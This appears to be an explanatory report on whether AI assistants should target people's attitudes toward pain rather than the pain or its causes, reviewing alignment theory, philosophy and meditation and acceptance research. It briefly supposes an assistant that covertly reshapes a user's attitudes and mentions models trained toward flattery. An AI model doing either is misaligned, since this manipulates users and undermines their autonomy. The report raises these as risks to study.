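# Should AI systems aim to change how people feel, or how they take what they feel?

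## The question, its terms and the argument behind it

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people want, or what is good for them. This requires deciding what such a system should aim at. The usual candidates are a person's instructions, preferences and welfare. A less familiar one is the person's attitude toward their own experience, meaning whether they mind, accept or welcome what they feel.

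The idea draws on research into pain and on much older religious and philosophical teaching. Acceptance means letting an unwanted experience be present without struggling against it, while remaining free to act on its cause. Training in acceptance can make pain less distressing, and in some experiments people report less distress even though they rate the sensation as strong as before. If a change of attitude can reduce distress without weakening the sensation, perhaps an AI system that serves people's good should work mainly on how they take what they feel, and only secondarily on the feeling or its causes.

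### A woman with back pain

Suppose a woman has had low back pain for nine years. She packs orders in a warehouse, and the lifting makes it worse. She tells an AI assistant that her back is bad again, she can't stand it any more, and she wants help. The assistant could help her get treatment, by finding a physiotherapist or writing to her doctor. It could help her change her work, by drafting a request for lighter duties or looking for another job. Or it could teach her to mind the pain less, with exercises in noticing the ache without fighting it.

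She could do all of these, and a sensible assistant would probably mention all of them. But she has little time this evening, and the makers of a system that talks with millions of people will have given it, on purpose or by accident, some tendency to offer one kind of help first. The question is which kind that should be.

Her complaint runs several things together. There is how strong the pain feels, which researchers call its sensory intensity, and there is how bad it feels, its unpleasantness. Pain researchers have a standard way of explaining the difference. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, a case study of a man called Roger, the researchers asked him to think of a radio: intensity is like how loud it sounds, unpleasantness like how much the sound bothers him. (Roger had amnesia, so they repeated the rating instructions every thirty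 seconds.)

Back pain researchers also measure the two separately. In *Self-reported pain and disability outcomes from an endogenous model*, participants marked the intensity of their pain on one 100-millimetre line and its unpleasantness on another. The "affective ratio" is unpleasantness divided by intensity. Suppose the woman marks 60 for intensity and 75 for unpleasantness, a ratio of 1.25. This would not be unusual, because unpleasantness often equals or exceeds intensity in clinical pain. If she practised acceptance for two months and then marked 60 and 45, her ratio would have fallen to 0.75 while her intensity rating stayed the same.

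Neither line measures whether she minds the ache. A runner whose legs burn on the last hill may find the burning very unpleasant and not mind it at all. The woman minds her ache a good deal, partly because she thinks it means another bad night and perhaps the loss of her job. Price (2000) called the emotions that attach to a pain's future implications "secondary affect" and distinguished them from its immediate unpleasantness. Bustan, Gonzalez-Roldan and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological, cognitive factors and contextual influences in pain and pain-related suffering*, gave 24 healthy students a third scale, for suffering. They left the word undefined so that the students would rate whatever they took suffering to be. The same group's earlier analysis had found that suffering ratings formed a separate component from intensity and unpleasantness.

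Most studies omit that third scale and measure only intensity and unpleasantness. The usual evidence that someone suffers less is therefore a lower unpleasantness rating, which is not quite a report that they mind the experience less. The difference is easy to overlook because "suffering" in everyday speech covers both unpleasantness and minding. This report uses the word more narrowly, to mean an unpleasant experience that the person minds.

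Finally, her pain has at least two causes in the world, something in her back and a job that aggravates it. She could start to mind the pain much less without either one changing.

### Why the attitude is second-order

The narrower meaning of suffering comes from the philosopher Michael Brady. In *Suffering as Experiential* (2022), he analyses an unpleasant experience as a sensation together with a desire that the sensation not be occurring. On his account, a person suffers when she has such an experience and also has an "occurrent" desire that the experience itself not be occurring. This further desire is what he means by minding.

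Brady counts the first of these desires as first-order because it concerns a sensation, and the second as second-order because it concerns an experience that already includes a desire. Jennifer Corns, the critic he was answering, had read him as requiring third-order attitudes, and doubted that her one-year-old could have them. Brady replied that minding does not require explicit thought about one's own mind, so a one-year-old who hates the noise of a lawnmower can mind it.

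The desire in this definition must be occurrent, meaning active at the moment, in that it pulls at attention, moves the person to act, or enters into her deliberations. The woman presumably always wants her back pain gone, in the sense that she would say so if asked, but that desire may be inactive while she is absorbed in a film. On Brady's account she would then have an unpleasant experience without suffering from it, and would start suffering again when the film ended and her attention returned to the ache.

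A second-order attitude of this kind is easy to confuse with a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that the capacity for second-order desires distinguishes persons. Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he did not want it. His wish is about a desire, whereas the woman's minding is about an experience. She would be in the smoker's position if she also wished that she minded her pain less.

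She might have no such wish. She might think that minding the pain keeps her pressing her employer for lighter work, and want to go on minding it until she gets that work. She endorses an attitude if, on reflection, she approves of it or of how she came to have it. Two people can mind the same pain equally but differ in whether they endorse minding it, and this difference matters when deciding whether help with an attitude respects a person's autonomy.

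### What an AI system aims at

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats alignment as a property that a system has only relative to a specified target. It distinguishes the normative problem of what the target ought to be, the epistemic problem of finding out what people actually want and what actions will lead to, and the dynamic problem that arises when the target changes over time. An assistant that worked on people's attitudes would face an unusual form of the dynamic problem, because it would be changing part of its own target.

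The best-known list of candidates comes from Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He distinguished six, which differ clearly in the woman's case. An assistant aligned with her *instructions* does what she literally asks, but "help" is a vague request. One aligned with her *expressed intentions* works out what she meant, which on a bad evening may be relief by bedtime. Her *revealed preferences* are those her behaviour shows, so nine years in the same warehouse might count as evidence that she prefers to stay there. Her *informed preferences* are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, including facts about treatments she has never heard of. Her *interest or well-being* is what is objectively good for her. *Values* concern what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it, and they include effects on other people,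 such as the colleague who would take over her lifting.

Gabriel favoured principles that combine these elements. His list of six does not include attitudes toward experience. They fit most naturally under well-being, through the claim that a large part of a person's well-being lies in these attitudes.

Developers commonly train assistants on people's judgments of which answers they prefer, and people can prefer an answer that does them little good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of users who prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. It also objects that safety rules set only a minimum standard, so a model can obey every prohibition and still fall short in ways that do subtle harm over long use. Anyone who accepts both points will want a positive account of what is good for the user, and "she suffers less" is an attractive starting point.

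A system can also treat a target as either a goal to maximise or a limit to respect. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints. Pomona College's notes on Nozick give the example of a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. He should kill if his goal is to minimise innocent deaths, but not if a side constraint forbids killing the innocent, however many people the killing would save. He may still save the others by any permissible means.

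Both kinds already exist in AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Gabriel expected such systems to fit more easily with moral theories that also maximise something than with theories built on rights. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, sets a few absolute limits on especially high-stakes conduct, called "hard constraints", and otherwise relies mostly on Claude's judgment.

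So "the assistant should care about her attitudes" could mean that it should try to reduce how much she minds as far as possible, or that it must never change her attitudes without her knowledge. An assistant built to do the first could easily violate the second.

### Older versions of the idea

The most quoted precursor of the distinction between what people feel and how they take it is a short Buddhist discourse, the Sallattha Sutta (SN 36.6), which Thanissaro Bhikkhu translates as *The Arrow*. The Buddha asks how a well-instructed disciple differs from an ordinary person, given that both feel pain. He answers that the ordinary person in pain grieves, laments and beats his breast, and so feels two pains, one physical and one mental, like a man hit by one arrow and then another. The disciple feels only the physical pain.

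In the discourse, both arrows are feelings. The Pali text, printed alongside an English version in Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 36.6*, describes two *vedanā*, one of the body and one of the mind. Modern retellings usually make the first arrow pain and the second arrow our reaction to it, but the discourse treats the attitude separately, as resistance. The ordinary person resists the painful feeling and, because he knows no escape from it except sensual pleasure, turns to that and becomes attached to pleasure too. The disciple knows another escape. He sees how feelings arise and pass away, and he experiences them as though "disjoined" from them.

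The Buddha does not quite recommend acceptance there, either. In Thanissaro's translation of the closing verse, the sage's "acceptance & rejection" have both ended. Bhikkhu Bodhi's translation, which appears in Reading Faithfully's *Sallasutta*, has "attraction and repulsion" instead, which is easier to reconcile with modern acceptance training. In both translations, the aim is release from birth, aging and death, which is much more than the woman asked for. The tradition also does not regard every painful mental feeling as a second arrow to avoid. In *The Challenge of Pain*, Anālayo (2018) counts the unpleasant feeling associated with renunciation among the commendable ones.

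The Stoics reached a similar conclusion by focusing on judgment. Epictetus argues in *The Handbook* that people are disturbed by their views of things, never by the things themselves; death is terrible only because people think it is. The book opens by separating what is up to us, including opinion, desire and aversion, from what is not, including the body. The woman's aversion to the ache is therefore up to her, but her back is not. Epictetus adds that uninstructed people blame others for their misfortunes, beginners blame themselves, and the fully instructed blame nobody. If the woman were fully instructed, she would not blame her employer for the ache, which would presumably suit the employer.

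Epicurus offered a different kind of reassurance. In *Vatican Sayings*, he wrote that "every pain is easily disregarded," because intense pain is short and lasting pain is slight. In *Principal Doctrines*, he added that long illnesses even allow more bodily pleasure than pain. This reassurance changes how a person takes her pain by changing what she believes about how long and how severe it will be. After nine years, the woman is in a position to dispute that belief. The freedom of the disciple in *The Arrow* does not depend on how long the pain will last.

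### The argument

The following case for aiming an AI system at attitudes is a reconstruction that combines claims different people have made for different purposes. None of the writers above defends all of it.

1. Training in acceptance lowers suffering while the sensation stays the same.
2. So how much a person suffers depends on her attitude toward what she feels.
3. Suffering is what is bad about pain.
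4. A system that serves a person's good should act where it can do most about what is bad for her.
5. Acting on her attitudes can respect her autonomy.

*Conclusion:* such a system should target attitudes toward experience.

The step from (1) to (2) follows the ordinary reasoning of an experiment, which holds one thing fixed, changes another, and checks whether the outcome changes. If the woman's ratings of intensity stay at 60 while her suffering drops, the sensation cannot have caused the drop. Whether (1) is true has to be tested in laboratory and clinical studies.

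Step (3) moves the argument from what happens to what matters, so no rating scale can settle it. It implies that if she stopped minding the ache altogether, the pain itself would no longer be bad, though the injury and the job might still be bad for other reasons. One can define suffering as unpleasantness that a person minds without accepting this. Brady, who supplies the definition, holds that pain is bad because it hurts.

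Principle (4) is about where to put effort, and it favours working on attitudes most when the alternatives are slow or unavailable. Treatment has a waiting list, and the employer may refuse. An exercise in noticing the ache takes ten minutes, and she can do it without anyone else's permission. It also suits a conversational assistant, which works through words and cannot do physical tasks such as lifting boxes.

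Step (5) preempts the objection that a machine has no business adjusting how people feel about their lives. The claim is only that such help *can* respect autonomy. Its defenders have in mind something like a meditation course that a person chooses and can leave.

The strength of the conclusion depends on what "target" means. On a weak reading, attitudes are one of the things an assistant may help with, alongside treatment and the job. Few people would object to that, and it hardly needs five premises to support it. On the strong reading, attitudes come first, ahead of the sensation and its causes, so the assistant would start with the exercise and leave the letter to her employer for later. This reading requires (3) to mean that suffering is *all* that is bad about pain. Someone also has to show that an assistant can help most by addressing attitudes, both for this woman and for the many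 others who write to it with some other trouble.

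## What acceptance does to pain in the laboratory

The argument's first premise is that training in acceptance lowers suffering and that it does so while the sensation stays the same. A laboratory is the best place to test whether the sensation stays the same, because a researcher can give the same painful stimulus to someone who is accepting it and to someone who is not. Researchers can't control back pain in this way. The volunteers in these experiments are mostly healthy, and the pain, usually from heat, lasts a few seconds.

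### How the ratings and the scans work

In most of these experiments, a researcher attaches a thermode, a small temperature-controlled plate, to the volunteer's arm or leg. People differ in how much heat they can take, so the researcher first adjusts the temperature for each person. In *Acceptance-Based Emotion Regulation Reduces Subjective and Physiological Pain Responses*, Haspert, Wieser and colleagues (2020) had volunteers change the temperature in half-degree steps until the plate went from hot to just painful. They repeated this until they had three readings, then the researchers set the plate one degree above each person's average, which came to about 46°C. After each ten-second burst of heat, the volunteers rated intensity and unpleasantness on separate scales from 0 to 100. They had learned the difference beforehand from the comparison with a radio.

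The effect size *d* is the difference between the average ratings of two groups or conditions, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

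Both ratings depend on what volunteers choose to report, and someone who has just had a lesson in accepting pain may mark the line lower out of politeness. Brain scans offer a partial check. The neurologic pain signature (NPS) is a pattern of brain activity that tracks pain driven by the strength of the stimulus. Researchers found it with a machine-learning program, which gave each voxel, a small cube of brain, a weight according to how activity there predicted pain. To score a new scan, they multiply the activity *x* in each voxel by its weight *w* and add up the results:

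NPS response = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

This turns a whole scan into one number. *Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Different Brain Patterns To Reduce Pain*, a research summary from the US government's centre for complementary health (NCCIH), describes the NPS as mostly insensitive to placebos. A companion pattern, SIIPS-1, tracks the part of pain that the stimulus does not explain, including the effects of expecting relief and feeling in control.

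In a trial at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, researchers using either pattern could tell painful heat from harmless warmth 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The NPS had a correlation of only 0.36 with the temperature of the plate. The patterns are accurate enough for comparing groups, but they would be a poor basis for telling a particular person that she is in less pain than she thinks.

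### When only the unpleasantness falls

The experiment that best fits the premise tested open monitoring, a form of meditation in which a person observes whatever arises, pain included, without judging or reacting to it. In *Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices* (2010), Perlman and colleagues applied painful heat to long-term meditators and to novices. During open monitoring, the heat became less unpleasant for the meditators than for the novices, with no significant difference in intensity. Both groups also tried focused attention, concentrating on a cross instead of the heat, which had no significant effect on either rating. The meditators' relief therefore does not look like distraction, since it appeared when they attended to the heat without judging or reacting to it.

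*Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, a systematic review (Ploesser and Martin, 2024), lists the study's participants as nine meditators and ten novices. A simple comparison of two groups that small would detect even a large difference (*d* = 0.8) only a little over a third of the time. The failure to find a difference in pain intensity is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

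A 2013 experiment by Lutz and colleagues, which Ploesser and Martin also describe, had 14 people in each group and found the same split. During the heat, brain scans showed more activity in the experts than in the novices in the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, regions that help to pick out important events. Before the heat, the experts had less activity than the novices in some of the same areas, and among the experts it was lower in those who had meditated longer. The experts seem to have dreaded the heat less but felt it just as much.

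But if a researcher adjusts the plate until each person rates the heat's intensity eight out of ten, experts and novices will start with equal ratings whatever their underlying sensitivity. *Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception*, a 2016 review, reports that Zen meditators in one experiment needed an average of 49.9°C to reach an intensity of six or seven out of ten, while the comparison group needed 47.9°C. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief*, another review, reports that long-term practitioners have higher pain thresholds and lower sensitivity even when they are not meditating. For these people, the sensation probably changed at some point in the years before the experiment, and adjusting the heat to each person's ratings hid the change.

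Nobody assigned long-term meditators to their years of practice, so people who take heat calmly may be more likely to take up meditation or stay with it. Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of people with at least 1,500 hours of practice in *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*. They found that these meditators had less negative feeling about pain, but concluded that weaknesses in the studies limit what anyone can infer about lasting traits.

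Training novices avoids part of this problem. In *Mindfulness meditation is related to sensory-affective uncoupling of pain* (2020), Zorn and colleagues studied experts with more than 10,000 hours of practice and novices with about 20. They found uncoupling in both groups, meaning that the unpleasantness of pain was less closely tied to its intensity. An ordinary person could manage 20 hours of practice by meditating for half an hour a day for about six weeks.

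In a further analysis from Zorn in 2021, which *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain* summarises, practitioners again rated the heat as less unpleasant than novices did, with no significant difference in intensity. How people relate to their thoughts and to pain may help explain this. In both groups, people who scored higher on cognitive defusion, the ability to see a thought as only a thought, found the heat less unpleasant but no less intense. So did people who catastrophised less, meaning they were less prone to dwell on pain and fear the worst. Defusion was the strongest predictor. These are correlations, but they link an attitude to the unpleasantness of pain and not to its intensity, which is close to what the premise requires.

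These researchers all inferred the attitude from the unpleasantness rating or from a questionnaire. In another experiment, participants rated it directly. Twelve Theravada Buddhist monks and nuns from monasteries in England and Italy, who had meditated for nearly 26,000 hours on average, took part alongside twelve people with an average of 130 hours. After each brief electric pulse to the hand, participants rated their pain, their aversion (the urge to get away from the experience, which is close to minding it) and their identification (how far they were caught up in the pain as their own).

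The less experienced group reported less aversion and less identification when they meditated than when they rested, and also less pain during open monitoring. The monastics reported less identification in all three kinds of meditation they tried, while their aversion stayed the same and their pain mostly did too. This partly separates how they took the pain from how much pain they felt, but the pain rating combined intensity and unpleasantness, so a fall in only one would have been hard to see. Oddly, monastics with more hours of practice reported more pain.

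The researchers also used a Granger causality test to examine whether aversion leads to pain or pain to aversion. The test checks whether earlier values of one quantity help to predict another, beyond what the second quantity's own history predicts. In the monastics, aversion after one pulse helped to predict pain at the next, and pain helped to predict aversion. In the less experienced group, pain helped to predict aversion but not the reverse, so their aversion followed their pain and did not add to it. This counts against the step from premise (1) to premise (2), because that group is much more like the people who would use an AI assistant. However, the test only covers prediction from one pulse to the next, and aversion could easily affect pain within the same second.

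*Differential Effects of Meditation States on Neural Pain Processing* (Kolev, Malinowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of electrical brain activity from 19 long-term and 15 short-term meditators in the same project. Meditation changed later processing of the pulse, but no kind of meditation changed the earliest responses, which reflect the signal arriving from the body. In the less experienced meditators, loving-kindness meditation (cultivating goodwill toward oneself and others) reduced a brain wave associated with attending to and evaluating an event. In the experts, focused attention and open monitoring changed how brain areas involved in attention and control worked together. This is the most direct recent evidence that meditating does not change the incoming signal. The same group had earlier found that experts dampen that signal even at rest, which is consistent with the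 higher thresholds.

### When the sensation weakens too

Other experiments found that acceptance also lowers the intensity of pain. Haspert and colleagues gave 30 healthy volunteers 24 bursts of heat each. On half the trials, the word ACCEPT appeared on a screen, and the volunteers were to let their feelings run their course, perhaps picturing them as clouds passing in the sky. On the other half, they saw PERCEIVE and were to feel the pain as it was, without using any strategy. Their training consisted of two practice trials of each kind. Because every volunteer did both kinds of trial, differences between people who choose to meditate and people who don't can't explain the result.

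After only a few minutes of instruction, pain intensity was slightly lower on the acceptance trials (*d* = 0.22), and unpleasantness was lower by about twice as much (*d* = 0.48). The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

In *Let it be*, Kober, Buhle and colleagues (2019) gave a similar pair of instructions to people who had never meditated (17 of them, according to Ploesser and Martin) and scanned their brains. When participants accepted the heat instead of reacting naturally, they felt far less negative about it (*d* = 1.51), and their NPS response fell by 26% (*d* = 0.65, p = 0.02). Kober and colleagues detected no increase in activity in the prefrontal areas that people use to control their responses deliberately. They concluded that acceptance changes the brain's first appraisal of the heat, leaving less of a reaction to control.

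The fall in the NPS is surprising given earlier work by some of the same researchers. Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, had people try to raise or lower their pain by thinking about it differently. Those efforts affected pain through a separate brain system from the one that carried the effect of the heat. Perhaps acceptance affects pain in a way that other mental efforts do not, or perhaps 17 people are too few to settle the question. The NPS also gives weight to parts of the insula and cingulate cortex that respond to how much an event matters, so it could fall somewhat without any change in the signal from the skin. The NPS findings and those of Kolev and colleagues may both be right for this reason.

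A larger study makes chance a less likely explanation. In *Mindfulness meditation and placebo modulate distinct multivariate neural signatures to reduce pain* (2024), Riegner and colleagues pooled two trials with 115 healthy participants. Over four sessions, 37 learned mindfulness meditation, while 20 learned a sham version, 19 received a placebo cream and 39 listened to an audiobook. According to NCCIH, the sham meditators believed they were practising mindfulness, but nobody taught them to attend to the breath without judgment. The researchers gave the placebo group painful heat, applied the cream and told them it relieved pain.

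Real meditation lowered pain intensity and unpleasantness more than any of the alternatives. It also lowered the NPS and a second pattern associated with negative emotion, but did not change SIIPS-1. The placebo cream lowered only SIIPS-1. If meditation were just a placebo, the two should have produced similar scans. But with meditation the sensation also clearly weakened, both in people's reports and in the NPS, which tracks the stimulus.

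The Wisconsin trial used mindfulness-based stress reduction, an eight-week course that clinics commonly teach. It combines meditation, attention to the body and yoga. The researchers assigned 127 people with no experience of meditation to this course, a waiting list, or a health programme of the same length that had its own expert teachers and a supportive group but no mindfulness. They had usable before-and-after pain data for 91 people.

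After the mindfulness course, the NPS response had fallen relative to the health programme (*d* = −0.43, p = 0.050). This result is of borderline significance and was one of six comparisons between groups on the two brain patterns, so it needs repeating. The ratings are a bigger problem for the premise. People who took the mindfulness course found the heat less unpleasant afterwards, but so did people in the health programme, who also rated it as less intense. Neither rating differed significantly between the two groups, so eight weeks of mindfulness training had no detectable advantage over eight weeks of the health programme in reducing unpleasantness, which is what acceptance is supposed to improve.

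The same researchers tested 30 long-term meditators, who rated the heat as less intense than the beginners did (*d* = −0.54) and much less unpleasant (*d* = −1.05). On average, the two groups did not differ in either brain pattern. The long-term meditators therefore reported less intense pain without showing a lower sensory pattern, whereas the course lowered that pattern without clearly changing beginners' intensity ratings. The researchers suggest that beginners work partly on the sensation and that experienced meditators rely more on how they interpret it. Consistent with this, more hours on retreat were associated with lower pain ratings and a lower SIIPS-1 within the experienced group. Hours of daily practice did not show the same benefit.

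### Expectation and the wish to please

Volunteers in a meditation study generally know what the researchers hope to find. Haspert and colleagues asked theirs how well they had managed to regulate the pain after every ACCEPT trial and no others, so almost any volunteer could have guessed which instruction was meant to help. The bodily measures give limited reassurance that such guesses did not shape what volunteers reported. Heart rate was lower in ACCEPT trials during a few of the seconds after the heat had stopped, and skin conductance, a measure of sweating, did not differ.

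Wanting to please affects what people report, and expecting relief can change the pain itself. Researchers can separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of expecting it by using a balanced placebo design, which varies what people get independently of what they are told they are getting. Davies and colleagues did this with 153 healthy adults in *How do placebo effects contribute to mindfulness-based analgesia?* (2022). Some practised focused-attention mindfulness for six 20-minute sessions, and others practised a sham. The researchers told half of each group that their training was mindfulness and the other half that it was a sham, which made four groups. A fifth group had no training.

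Compared with no training, all four kinds of training made pain less intense and less unpleasant, and raised people's tolerance of it. The results did not differ significantly by whether the mindfulness was real or by which label people had heard. But people who *believed* they had received mindfulness, rightly or wrongly, had higher pain thresholds and tolerance, and their expectation of relief statistically accounted for the gain in tolerance. *The role of placebo effects in mindfulness-based analgesia*, Davies's doctoral thesis, reports that expectation also fully accounted for the fall in unpleasantness.

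The thesis covers three studies, one of them in people with chronic pain, and concludes that mindfulness did not outperform a sham on any pain outcome. *Pain, mindfulness, and placebo* (Lopes, Sampaio and Tavares, 2024) reports that in the earliest study, with 93 people, mindfulness lowered unpleasantness more than the sham did, although neither lowered it relative to no treatment. This may be an exception to the thesis's conclusion, but it is weak support for mindfulness.

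These results are hard to use against acceptance because the training focused attention on the breath and body. Perlman and colleagues had also found no effect from focused attention, even in experts. The training sessions were short, and people did most of them at home with a recording. A study of decentering, which means stepping back from thoughts and feelings and observing them, tested something closer to acceptance. According to Anesthesiology News' *Mindfulness Success for Pain May Be Partly a Placebo Effect* (2022), a brief course of decentering reduced neither rating, whereas raising people's expectations reduced both.

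Some evidence, however, suggests that meditation does more than raise expectations of relief. Relief from raised expectations can depend on the body's own opioids, which the drug naloxone blocks. In an experiment that Ploesser and Martin describe, meditation lowered pain intensity by 24% and unpleasantness by 33% in people who received naloxone, and by 21% and 36% in people who received salt water. Blocking the opioids made no significant difference. Expectation was still relevant, since people given naloxone who expected more relief also got more. *Brief mindfulness training can mitigate the influence of prior expectations*, by Vencatachellum, van der Meulen and colleagues, presents evidence that training can weaken the effect of expectations on pain. If so, placebos should relieve pain less in meditators than in other people.

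A 2015 trial by Zeidan and colleagues, with 80 healthy volunteers, allows a rough estimate of how much of the *separation* between the two ratings is due to expectation. It had the same four kinds of group as Riegner's pooled study and was very likely one of the two trials in the pool, so it should not count as separate confirmation. Ploesser and Martin give the average falls in each rating, which are enough to calculate the affective ratio, unpleasantness divided by intensity.

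| Group | Fall in intensity | Fall in unpleasantness | Resulting fall in affective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness meditation | 27% | 44% | 23% |
| Sham meditation | 8% | 27% | 21% |
| Placebo cream | 11% | 13% | 2% |

The woman with back pain began at 60 for intensity and 75 for unpleasantness. If her ratings fell by the same percentages, real meditation would bring them to about 44 and 42, and sham meditation to about 55 and 55. Real meditation would help her more, but her affective ratio, which started at 1.25, would end at 0.96 with real meditation and 0.99 with the sham. If learning to attend without judgment were what separates unpleasantness from sensation, the ratio should have fallen much further with real meditation. In the experiment, real meditation differed from the sham mostly in making the heat feel less intense.

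This calculation uses group averages and assumes that unpleasantness is proportional to intensity when nothing else changes, which is only roughly true. The sham may also have contained some of the active ingredient, since sitting quietly with one's eyes closed while in pain is a bit like accepting it. Relief in the sham group came with slower breathing, so relaxation may have helped. Still, the Wisconsin trial had similar results. The mindfulness course and the control did about equally well on unpleasantness, and the advantage specific to mindfulness was in the brain pattern that tracks the stimulus. The premise is that acceptance makes pain less unpleasant without changing the sensation, but in both trials the controls matched most of the drop in unpleasantness, and the effect they didn't match was on sensation.

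Two trials from 2026 qualify these findings slightly. In *Waiting for pain*, people awaiting a painful procedure listened to a ten-minute guided meditation, which made them more mindful but did not lower the intensity of the pain. Instructions to worry raised it. So a bad attitude can apparently intensify pain even when brief training in a better one does not reduce it. *Optimizing Expectations Leads to Enhanced Efficacy of a Mindfulness‐Based Intervention* (Salzmann, Euteneuer and colleagues, 2026) measured mood and stress instead of pain. Praising the exercise in advance helped people who expected little from it, but among people who already expected a lot, stress fell less with the praise than without it.

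### What is left of the premise

Premise (1) is too strong as a general statement, because acceptance often changes the sensation. It did so in Haspert's volunteers after a few minutes' instruction and in Riegner's after four sessions, and long-term meditators seem to be less sensitive to heat in the first place. *The Effects of Mindfulness‐Based Programs on Pain‐Related Cognitions*, a November 2026 meta-analysis, found low-certainty evidence that mindfulness programmes also lowered pain intensity in people with chronic musculoskeletal pain, compared with no intervention.

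When healthy people accept a brief pain, its unpleasantness usually falls by more than its intensity. The evidence for this comes from an experiment that compared people with themselves, several comparisons of experts with novices, and at least one study of novices with about 20 hours of training. For experienced meditators practising open monitoring, unpleasantness falls with no detectable change in intensity, though the groups studied were small and their members had chosen the practice. For beginners with a few hours of training, it is unclear how much of the extra fall in unpleasantness comes from acceptance and how much from expecting to feel better.

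The modest version gives weaker support to premise (2), that suffering depends on attitude, because when the pain also becomes less intense, some of the relief may come from the weaker sensation. The mind is involved whether the relief comes from expectation or acceptance, but expecting a pain to ease is a different attitude from being willing to have it if it does not. An assistant trying to produce that expectation would teach quite different lessons from one trying to produce that willingness.

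The unpleasantness rating is also only a stand-in for suffering. The experiment with the monastics came closest to measuring whether people minded their pain, and it found less aversion during meditation only in the group with little experience. Its participants, like those in nearly all the other experiments, were healthy and knew that the pain was harmless, that it would end soon, and that they could leave, whereas the woman in the warehouse knows none of this about her back pain.

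## What acceptance-based therapy does for people with chronic pain

Unlike the volunteers in the heat experiments, people with chronic pain (pain lasting more than three months) usually can't stop it whenever they like, and many have been trying for years. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a form of cognitive behavioural therapy, is the treatment that most directly teaches them acceptance. It aims to help patients act on their values "while in contact with continuing pain and discomfort" (Freitas Ramos and Dias, 2021, *Acceptance and commitment therapy for chronic pain*). It does not directly aim to make the pain weaker.

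### The six processes

ACT therapists try to build "psychological flexibility", the ability to stay open to unpleasant inner experiences while acting in line with one's values. They work on six processes:

- *Acceptance* has the same meaning as before, but ACT applies it to thoughts and emotions as well as to pain.
- *Defusion*, as in the heat experiments, is seeing a thought as only a thought. The woman with back pain learns to see "I'm going to lose my job" as a thought she is having, which may or may not be true.
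- *Present-moment awareness* is attention to what is happening now, which patients practise through mindfulness exercises.
- *Self-as-context* is the idea that a person observes her thoughts and feelings and is not the same thing as them. Therapists compare them to clouds, and the person to the sky.
- *Values* are what matters to her, such as being a good friend. Goals are the steps she takes to live by them.
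- *Committed action* is the habit of taking those steps, whether or not she is in pain that day.

Values and committed action concern what the woman does, while the other four processes concern how she takes what she feels.

*The efficacy of a clustered group-based acceptance and commitment therapy* (Danielsson, Bergvik and colleagues, 2025) describes a course at a hospital in northern Norway day by day. Some patients lived up to 790 km away, so the therapists replaced the usual weekly meetings with three blocks of three days, four weeks apart. On the first day, patients use a "lifeline" to picture the course of their lives and judge how well their actions have matched their values. They also do exercises in "creative hopelessness", which are meant to show them that their attempts to control or avoid suffering haven't worked. By the third day, they mark on a target how closely they live by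 their values in areas such as work, relationships and health, and plan what to do about it.

Acceptance first appears by name on the timetable in the second block, about a month later. In the third block, patients imagine steering a boat towards their values when demons, such as fears and doubts, climb aboard and threaten them. If they stop to fight the demons, the boat stops too. The therapists advise them to keep steering and let the demons stay.

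### Acceptance and resignation

In creative hopelessness, the patient gives up trying to control her pain so that she can get on with other things. A resigned patient gives up those other things too, as if she had let the demons aboard in the boat story and then stopped steering.

The reason for giving up control is practical. Danielsson and colleagues point out that avoidance, withdrawal and close attention to the painful spot help people recover from a fresh injury, but are ineffective against chronic pain and may make it worse. These responses also take time and effort. A patient who stops struggling regains some of both, and the therapy is meant to help her use them for what she values.

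The standard measure of acceptance, the Chronic Pain Acceptance Questionnaire, reflects this distinction. It has 20 statements, which patients rate from 0 to 6. Nine concern "pain willingness", which is roughly the recognition that avoiding and controlling pain has its limits. Eleven concern "activity engagement", or pursuing the activities of life regardless of pain. In principle, a patient who had stopped trying to control her pain, and stopped doing everything else too, could score the full 54 points for willingness and none for engagement. Her total of 54 out of 120 would be almost the same as the average at the start of the Norwegian trial, 53, so her resignation would show only in the separate scores.

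Even the separate scores don't show whether the woman has done anything about the lifting, because none of the statements cover it. She could raise her engagement score either by seeing more of her friends or by packing orders despite the pain.

### How much acceptance rises

*Do Acceptance- and Mindfulness-Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility* (Sanabria-Mazo, Rodríguez-Freire and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review of whether such therapies change people's attitudes. It covers 60 randomised trials with 6,692 participants. Forty tested ACT, and most of the rest tested mindfulness courses. The reviewers report effects as *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples.

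Acceptance rose by *g* = 0.77 immediately after treatment, compared with control groups, across 38 trials. The effect fell to 0.59 at follow-ups within six months and 0.41 at later ones. By the usual convention, the first two effects are medium and the last is small.

The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low and judged 53 of the 60 trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly because patients rate themselves and know which treatment they have had. This is hard to avoid with a talking therapy, and Sanabria-Mazo and colleagues advise against reading too much into the overall rating. But it is a particular problem when measuring acceptance, because patients who have spent eight weeks hearing that struggling with pain is futile know which answers would count as good.

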